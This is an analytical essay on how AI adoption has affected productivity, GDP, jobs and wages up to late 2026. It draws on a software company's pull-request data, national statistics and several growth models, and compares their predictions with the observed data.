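Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that even Jones and Tonetti's fast case is too slow. It predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because robots should match a typical person at general physical work by around 2030. It argues that the elasticity of substitution would then stop mattering, since people would no longer be the weak link. This is only partly right, because a low elasticity makes any scarce input a bottleneck, and the post itself predicts that energy will be one. But energy is a different kind of bottleneck from human care or judgement, because robots can build power stations.

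The 2030 date is the weakest part of this argument. It comes from extending a trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, which researchers measured mostly on computer work, to jobs such as wiring old buildings and caring for people with dementia. Jones thinks growth will speed up only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. If robots did reach that point in 2030, his model would also predict very fast growth.

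In a survey of experts, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026) found that forecasts differ mainly because the experts disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

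## What AI adoption has done to productivity and output so far

AI has made some people much faster at individual tasks, but the gain is smaller for finished products and smaller still in national statistics. The evidence is clearest in software, because programmers adopted AI early, use it heavily, and leave a record of almost everything they do.

### A company that told its engineers to double their output

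In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally check before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

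The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. Something other than AI could have raised everyone's output, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they first used an AI tool, then subtracted the change over the same months among co-workers whose use of AI stayed the same. They estimated that starting to use AI immediately raised a developer's output by about 12%. The gain grew with use, reaching 46% at the level of use in April 2026.

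The rest of the doubling was a rise shared by developers whether or not they used the tools. AI may have caused some of this rise too, because the company also introduced automated code reviewers that affected everybody at once. Two stricter comparisons put the gain from starting to use AI at only 14% and 18%. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero, though both methods tend to understate a gain that builds up over time. So the size of the effect is uncertain even with unusually good data. Developers also chose when to start and how much to use AI, and the heaviest users may have been people who were about to produce more anyway.

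The developers mostly did more real work, rather than splitting the same work into smaller pieces to hit the target. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But none of these checks measures the value of the additional code, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

The extra code also had to go through review. The company's total number of pull requests tripled while its number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many. Reviewers coped by checking less. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The company did not undo changes more often than before, but problems such as code that nobody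 fully understands can take years to become expensive. If they do, some of the measured gain came from putting off costs.

Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, or from roughly $2 to $19 per pull request. Even so, it remained small compared with an engineer's pay.

He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case because it is enthusiastic about AI and puts no limit on its use. Much of the world's important software is old, and even at this company, starting to use AI raised output in older code by only 12%, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. In code the company began since 2022, the increase was 44%.

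### From code to products

More changes to a program's code matter to customers only if they improve the program. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads.

The formula for bottleneck tasks gives a sense of why. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing it and getting it approved. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the tasks, 2.8 times as much code and no change in anything else gives

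1 / (0.36/2.8 + 0.64) ≈ 1.30

or 30% more releases. Unlimited free code would give only 56% more. The 36% is a number chosen to fit, so this is an illustration and doesn't prove that bottlenecks are the cause. It does suggest that AI would add more by speeding up the other 64% than by writing code even faster. AI agents already do some of that work, and the automated reviewers at He and colleagues' company are one example.

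More releases with no matching rise in downloads could mean that existing users get better software, or that developers compete harder for the same users, as the two insurers did with their targeting systems. In the second case, much of the extra work cancels out. The number of releases doesn't show which is happening.

Software is only about 2% of US GDP, so under Hulten's formula a 30% productivity gain across the whole industry would add just 0.6% to the economy, or 0.2 points a year if spread over three years. Even such a large gain in one industry would therefore barely show in national figures, unless the better software also raised productivity in the industries that use it.

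### How many firms use AI, and how much

Surveys differ widely on how many firms use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, based on the Census Bureau's business survey. Around the same time, researchers at the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and Macquarie University asked nearly 6,000 senior executives a common set of questions, and 69% of the businesses reported using AI (American Action Forum, *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*). Part of the gap is probably because the Census Bureau asks only about the previous two weeks and surveys many small firms, which use AI less than large ones.

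People often use AI whether or not their employer has a policy on it. In August 2025, 37% of US workers used generative AI tools, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (2026).

The surveys agree more on how much firms use AI. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives of typical US firms and found adoption widespread but shallow. The executives thought AI had already raised productivity and expected further gains, especially in finance and highly skilled services. Measured gains were smaller than the executives perceived and seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, less from cutting costs. That is encouraging for workers, but some of the higher demand may have come from customers switching from rivals, which doesn't benefit the economy as a whole.

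Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, says most firms have not yet really used AI, as Feng reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He says perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and have become much more productive. Some others are less productive than before because they have hired people to experiment with AI but have not yet seen results.

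In a hypothetical economy where 10% of firms gain 15% in productivity, another 15% lose 5% and the rest see no change, average productivity rises by 0.75%. A journalist who visited only the successful firms would see a gain of 15%.

To explain why gains are so uneven, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey emphasises the time people spend checking AI's work, which he calls a "verification tax" in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). A lawyer who needs five hours to write a motion, and three hours to check one written by AI, saves no more than two hours, however fast the AI writes. Frey therefore expects the largest gains where mistakes do little harm and results are easy to test. In customer support, for example, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14%, mostly among beginners.

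Frey also cites a trial in which experienced programmers working on their own projects were 19% slower with AI. That trial used tools from early 2025 and is a poor guide to current ones. In He and colleagues' study, senior engineers gained about as much as junior ones. The point about checking has held up better, since the company in that study ran short of reviewers. But the company responded by reviewing less, so firms can evidently skip some of the checking, at some risk.

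How a firm is organised also matters. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, propose multiplying AI's contribution by two fractions, one for how well the hierarchy lets AI specialists help the people doing the work and the other for whether staff have good reasons to use AI properly. If each fraction is 0.7, about half of the potential gain is lost. They measure neither fraction, so this is more a way of thinking about the problem than a finding.

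### The national figures

In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since the summer of 2020. Output grew by 4.9% and hours did not change. Over the year to that quarter, output per hour grew by a more ordinary 2.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

One strong quarter accounts for about half of that year's growth. Growth in the three quarters before it averaged an annual rate of about 1.6%. BLS first reported an annual rate of 3.6% for the strong quarter and raised it to 4.9% a month later, mainly because of new data on output. That revision raised the level of output per hour by about 0.3%, more than a year's worth of the software gain estimated above.

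Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019. Most economists who study the question closely think the improvement began too early for AI to explain it, since ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a working paper by Federal Reserve staff, that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has so far been small, though they expect large and lasting effects eventually. Most of their analysis dates from June 2026, before the strong quarter.

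Furman's estimate is in the same range. He thinks AI has added about 0.5 percentage points in total to output per hour since 2019. Output per hour is now roughly 5% higher than it would have been at the previous cycle's pace, so AI would explain about a tenth of the difference.

Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is more pessimistic. According to Feng, he calculated that labour productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP, and that TFP growth in 2026 was negative, meaning that the same people and equipment produced less. His result for 2025 conflicts with BLS figures, which attribute 0.8 of that year's 2.2 points to TFP. Mihov has a better case for early 2026. If extra capital and a more skilled workforce kept adding 1.3 points a year, as they did in 2025, labour productivity growth of 1.6% leaves only 0.3 points for TFP, and the surge in data centres could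 easily have raised capital's contribution. But Mihov spoke in July, and third-quarter data weaken his conclusion for the whole year.

Frey uses a productivity series that the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco adjusts for utilisation, meaning how hard firms run their machines and staff. When orders are strong, a half-empty workshop fills up and output per hour rises without any improvement in technology. The bank estimates this effect and removes it. Frey reports that the adjusted measure grew by only 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025, against 1.8% for the headline figure.

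That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the 1.8% is an annualised rate for a single quarter and the 0.2% covers a full year. Frey also calls the adjusted series labour productivity, although the page he links to shows TFP. The adjustment still matters because AI investment has kept suppliers and builders busy. Some of the recent rise in output per hour may come from firms working harder to meet that demand, which would look like a gain from using AI but would vanish in a slowdown.

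In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review last updated in March 2026, Alex Imas thought AI gains were starting to show in the aggregate data after a large upward revision to the data. He had earlier found no trace of AI there.

A better test is to compare industries. If AI is raising productivity, it should do so most in information, finance and professional services, where people can use it most, and least in construction or hotels. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) made this comparison for the Federal Reserve in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. Productivity has grown faster in the more exposed industries, but it did so before generative AI too, and the gap has been fairly steady. This counts against Imas's reading, at least up to the date of the Federal Reserve note in July. AI has most plausibly added something to national productivity, perhaps half a per cent in total,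 which is too little to separate from data revisions and the business cycle.

### A delay or a lasting shortfall

Electric motors and computers also took years to show up in productivity statistics. In 2021, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offered an explanation that they called the productivity J-curve. To benefit from a new general-purpose technology, firms have to redesign their work, retrain staff and reorganise their data. Statisticians count the hours spent on this investment but mostly don't count what those hours produce, because nobody sells it. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, like the letter J.

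In an idealised economy, 100 people each make one unit a year. For three years, ten of them stop making units to work on reorganisation. Once it is finished, those ten return to production, and each of the 100 makes 1.1 units a year.

| | Before | Years 1 to 3 | From year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output per person | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Output per person, counting reorganisation at cost | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

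Measured productivity falls by 10% when nothing has gone wrong. It then jumps by 22%, which overstates the true gain of 10%.

In this example, reorganising lowers measured growth only in the first year. The ten people are still reorganising during the next two years, but productivity stays at 0.90. Likewise, in a real economy, hidden investment can conceal a full point of productivity growth every year only if the share of working time that goes into it rises by about a point every year. After five years, reorganisation would take up an extra twentieth of all working time, and surveys of firms ought to pick that up. The J-curve can therefore explain a few disappointing years, but it becomes less convincing each year after that.

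Some of the evidence is consistent with a delay in productivity gains. Furman says some firms are on the downward part of the curve because they work more hours without producing more. The company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to reach its target, and most of the gain came with accumulated use. Mary Daly, the president of the San Francisco Fed, argued in *The AI Moment?* (2026) that transformations take time, and recommended looking for early signs in the data and inside businesses.

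Other evidence fits it less well. He and colleagues followed average developers month by month and found that most of the gain came in the first month of use. The gain was 32% after three months, 27% after six and 41% after nine, which looks like a quick improvement followed by a somewhat noisy plateau.

Several observations would help to tell a delay from a lasting shortfall:

- Firms that adopted AI early should pull ahead of similar firms that adopted later. If their advantage stops growing after a year or two, there is no hidden investment waiting to pay off.
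- The productivity gap between exposed and unexposed industries should widen. It had not clearly done so by mid-2026.
- The distance between coding activity and releases should narrow as firms rearrange their other tasks. If it stays as wide as Demirer, Musolff and Yang found, a bottleneck is a better explanation than a delay.
- Firms should report that they spend less time on reorganisation as their gains arrive.

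Rapid progress in AI makes all of these tests harder. A firm that has just reorganised its work around a chatbot has to do so again for agents that work alone for a day, so it may start a new J-curve before finishing the old one. Productivity could then stay low for a long time because the technology is improving quickly, and it would be hard to distinguish this from low productivity caused by a disappointing technology.

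Even if the delay hypothesis is right and a large gain arrives in 2029, that gain could still be a level effect, which raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

### What building data centres adds to GDP

GDP includes spending on data centres at once, long before anybody benefits from what they compute, but leaves out investment in reorganisation. AI can therefore raise output before it raises productivity anywhere else, which is the reverse of the problem in most of the models.

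AI investment adds less to GDP when the equipment is imported. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. If an American company pays $100 for a foreign-made server, investment and imports both rise by $100, leaving GDP unchanged. If the company also pays local builders and electricians $40 to install the server, GDP rises by $40. The United States imports most of the expensive parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that AI-related products made up 23% of all US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023.

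Soto and colleagues added up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers to growth and then deducted net imports of computers and parts. Axios reports the results for two quarters, in percentage points of annualised GDP growth:

| Quarter | AI-related spending | Net imports of computers and parts | Net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | +0.75 | −0.61 | +0.14 |
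| First quarter of 2026 | about +1.18 | −0.45 | +0.73 |

The AI build-out accounted for about a third of the economy's 2.1% growth in the first quarter of 2026. It had added almost nothing the quarter before, despite heavy spending. Its contribution averaged a little over 0.4 percentage points over the two quarters.

The third quarter of 2026 looks more like the end of 2025. Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The economist Menzie Chinn, in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), finds that the contributions to growth from investment in computers and software and from imports of computers and chips roughly cancelled out. If so, most of that quarter's rapid growth came from other sources.

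Analysts at the firm Euler estimate that AI imports subtracted about 1.5 points from US GDP growth in the third quarter, according to Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026). Companies were hurrying to import equipment before new tariffs took effect on 4 December. Buying imported equipment leaves GDP unchanged, because statisticians count it as investment and then subtract it as an import. The estimate therefore doesn't support the newspaper's conclusion that AI is holding back American growth.

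These estimates are rough because national accounts don't list AI separately. Soto and colleagues therefore have to include ordinary office computers and power lines for factories, and they leave out networking equipment.

A more serious problem is that we can't infer from a net contribution of 0.4 points how fast the economy would have grown without AI. The AI build-out competes with other projects for builders, chips and loans. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025, and that spending on other kinds of equipment has barely risen in two years. Home building fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter, while investment in computers rose by 37.4%, according to the early estimates in Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026). Some of this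 other investment would have happened without the AI build-out. But AI may also have raised growth indirectly, because rising AI shares have made wealthy households richer, and Baker thinks their spending explains much of the growth in consumption.

Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies spent the same amount on data centres every year, that spending would add nothing to GDP growth, and if they cut back, it would reduce growth. Any further growth from AI would then have to come from using the data centres.

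### Jobs

No official data series shows large numbers of people leaving work because of AI. Several studies find narrower effects, mostly in hiring and among young people.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026) reports a similar pattern in *Generative AI*: since late 2022, French employers have cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than in others, but total employment in the exposed occupations has not noticeably fallen.

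Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Young Canadians also had more trouble finding work in jobs with little exposure to AI. The other studies should therefore be read with caution, because a weak market for beginners could have many causes. The American and French results are harder to dismiss because both compare jobs more exposed to AI with less exposed ones.

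The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while other employment has grown by 4.4 million. The shortfall comes from people whom firms never hired, and the researchers name AI as a possible cause.

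It can hardly be the only one, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and few firms had done anything with it. Mihov thinks technology companies hired too many people during and after the pandemic and now use AI as an excuse to cut back. He also notes that demand for radiologists, whom many people expected AI to replace, has gone up because AI lets each of them read far more scans.

The effect on output depends mostly on what people who would otherwise have had office jobs do instead. In Barkan's model they would stay at home, and output would fall. Employment outside white-collar work grew by six times as much as white-collar employment fell, so the economy as a whole has plenty of work. But if someone who would have been a junior analyst now earns less in a warehouse or a restaurant, part of what firms save is lost to the economy, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's account of rent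 dissipation. None of these studies follows people closely enough to measure this.

Both Frey and Soto et al. raise a problem that would develop more slowly. People learn to judge work by doing it as beginners. If firms stop hiring beginners, in ten years they may have too few experts to check what AI produces, and the need for checking already limits the gains from AI.

### The models beside the data

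The models make different predictions about wages, profits, saving and interest rates, so data on these can help show which model, if any, describes the economy so far.

Real hourly compensation grew by 0.7% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by 2.4%. The labour share fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Profits per unit of output in companies outside finance rose by 18.7% over the same year, according to BLS.

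Nearly every model of automation, including those in which output grows quickly, predicts a falling labour share and rising profits, so these trends don't help much in choosing between models. They may not come from AI at all, since productivity surged in the third quarter and pay often takes time to catch up.

Spending and interest rates are more informative about whether automation has left the economy short of customers. If it had, sales would be weak and interest rates would be falling. Consumer spending and private investment together grew at an annual rate of 5.8% in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and the interest rate on ten-year government bonds has risen by about a percentage point in a year. Baker says most commentators attribute the rise in rates to AI spending, but suspects investors may expect higher rates from the Federal Reserve.

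Rising interest rates and a falling labour share match the early stage of Fornaro and Wolf's model, before weak consumption pulls rates down. So the present boom is not good evidence against a later slump, particularly if Baker is right that households are drawing on savings and stock-market gains to keep spending. He estimates that the total real wage bill grew by only 0.6% over the year.

The table compares the models with the United States in late 2026. Growth rates are over the latest year unless it gives another period.

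| Model | What it predicts | What the data show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers leave as wages fall (Barkan) | Hours, wages and output fall while profits rise | Hours +0.2%, real hourly pay +0.7%, output +2.6%, profits up strongly | Absent, apart from the profits |
| Automation removes overpaid jobs (Acemoglu and Restrepo) | Displaced workers move to worse-paid jobs, and TFP rises by less than firms save | White-collar jobs down 0.7 million since April 2023, other jobs up 4.4 million; no figures on what the same people now earn | Untestable so far |
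| Firms compete for the same customers (Red Queen effect) | Activity rises much more than sales, and profits gain little | In software, far more code but no matching rise in downloads; total profits up strongly | Possibly present in software, absent overall |
| Each firm ignores lost customers (*The AI Layoff Trap*) | Mass layoffs and falling profits in industries with many small firms | Less hiring but no wave of layoffs; no profit figures for those industries | Absent overall, untestable by industry |
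| Lower wages cut saving and investment (overlapping generations) | Wages, saving by the young and the capital stock fall | Wages up, business investment growing at a 12.7% annual rate in the third quarter, some households drawing on savings | Absent |
| Spending falls short (Imas; Fornaro and Wolf's slump) | Unemployment rises, sales weaken, interest rates fall | Unemployment moderate in mid-2026, private demand strong, long-term rates up about a point | Absent now, untestable for the period after the investment boom |
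| Level effect with bottlenecks | Growth rises for some years and then returns to its old rate | Output per hour +2.3% a year since 2019, against 1.5% in the previous cycle, with an early start that points away from AI | Untestable until growth either slows or keeps rising |
| Productivity J-curve | Weak measured productivity while firms reorganise, then a surge | Some firms putting in more hours for no extra output; no widening gap between exposed and other industries by mid-2026 | Untestable so far |
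| Explosive growth | Output growth accelerates year after year | Output +2.6%, with one quarter at an annual rate of 4.9% | Absent |
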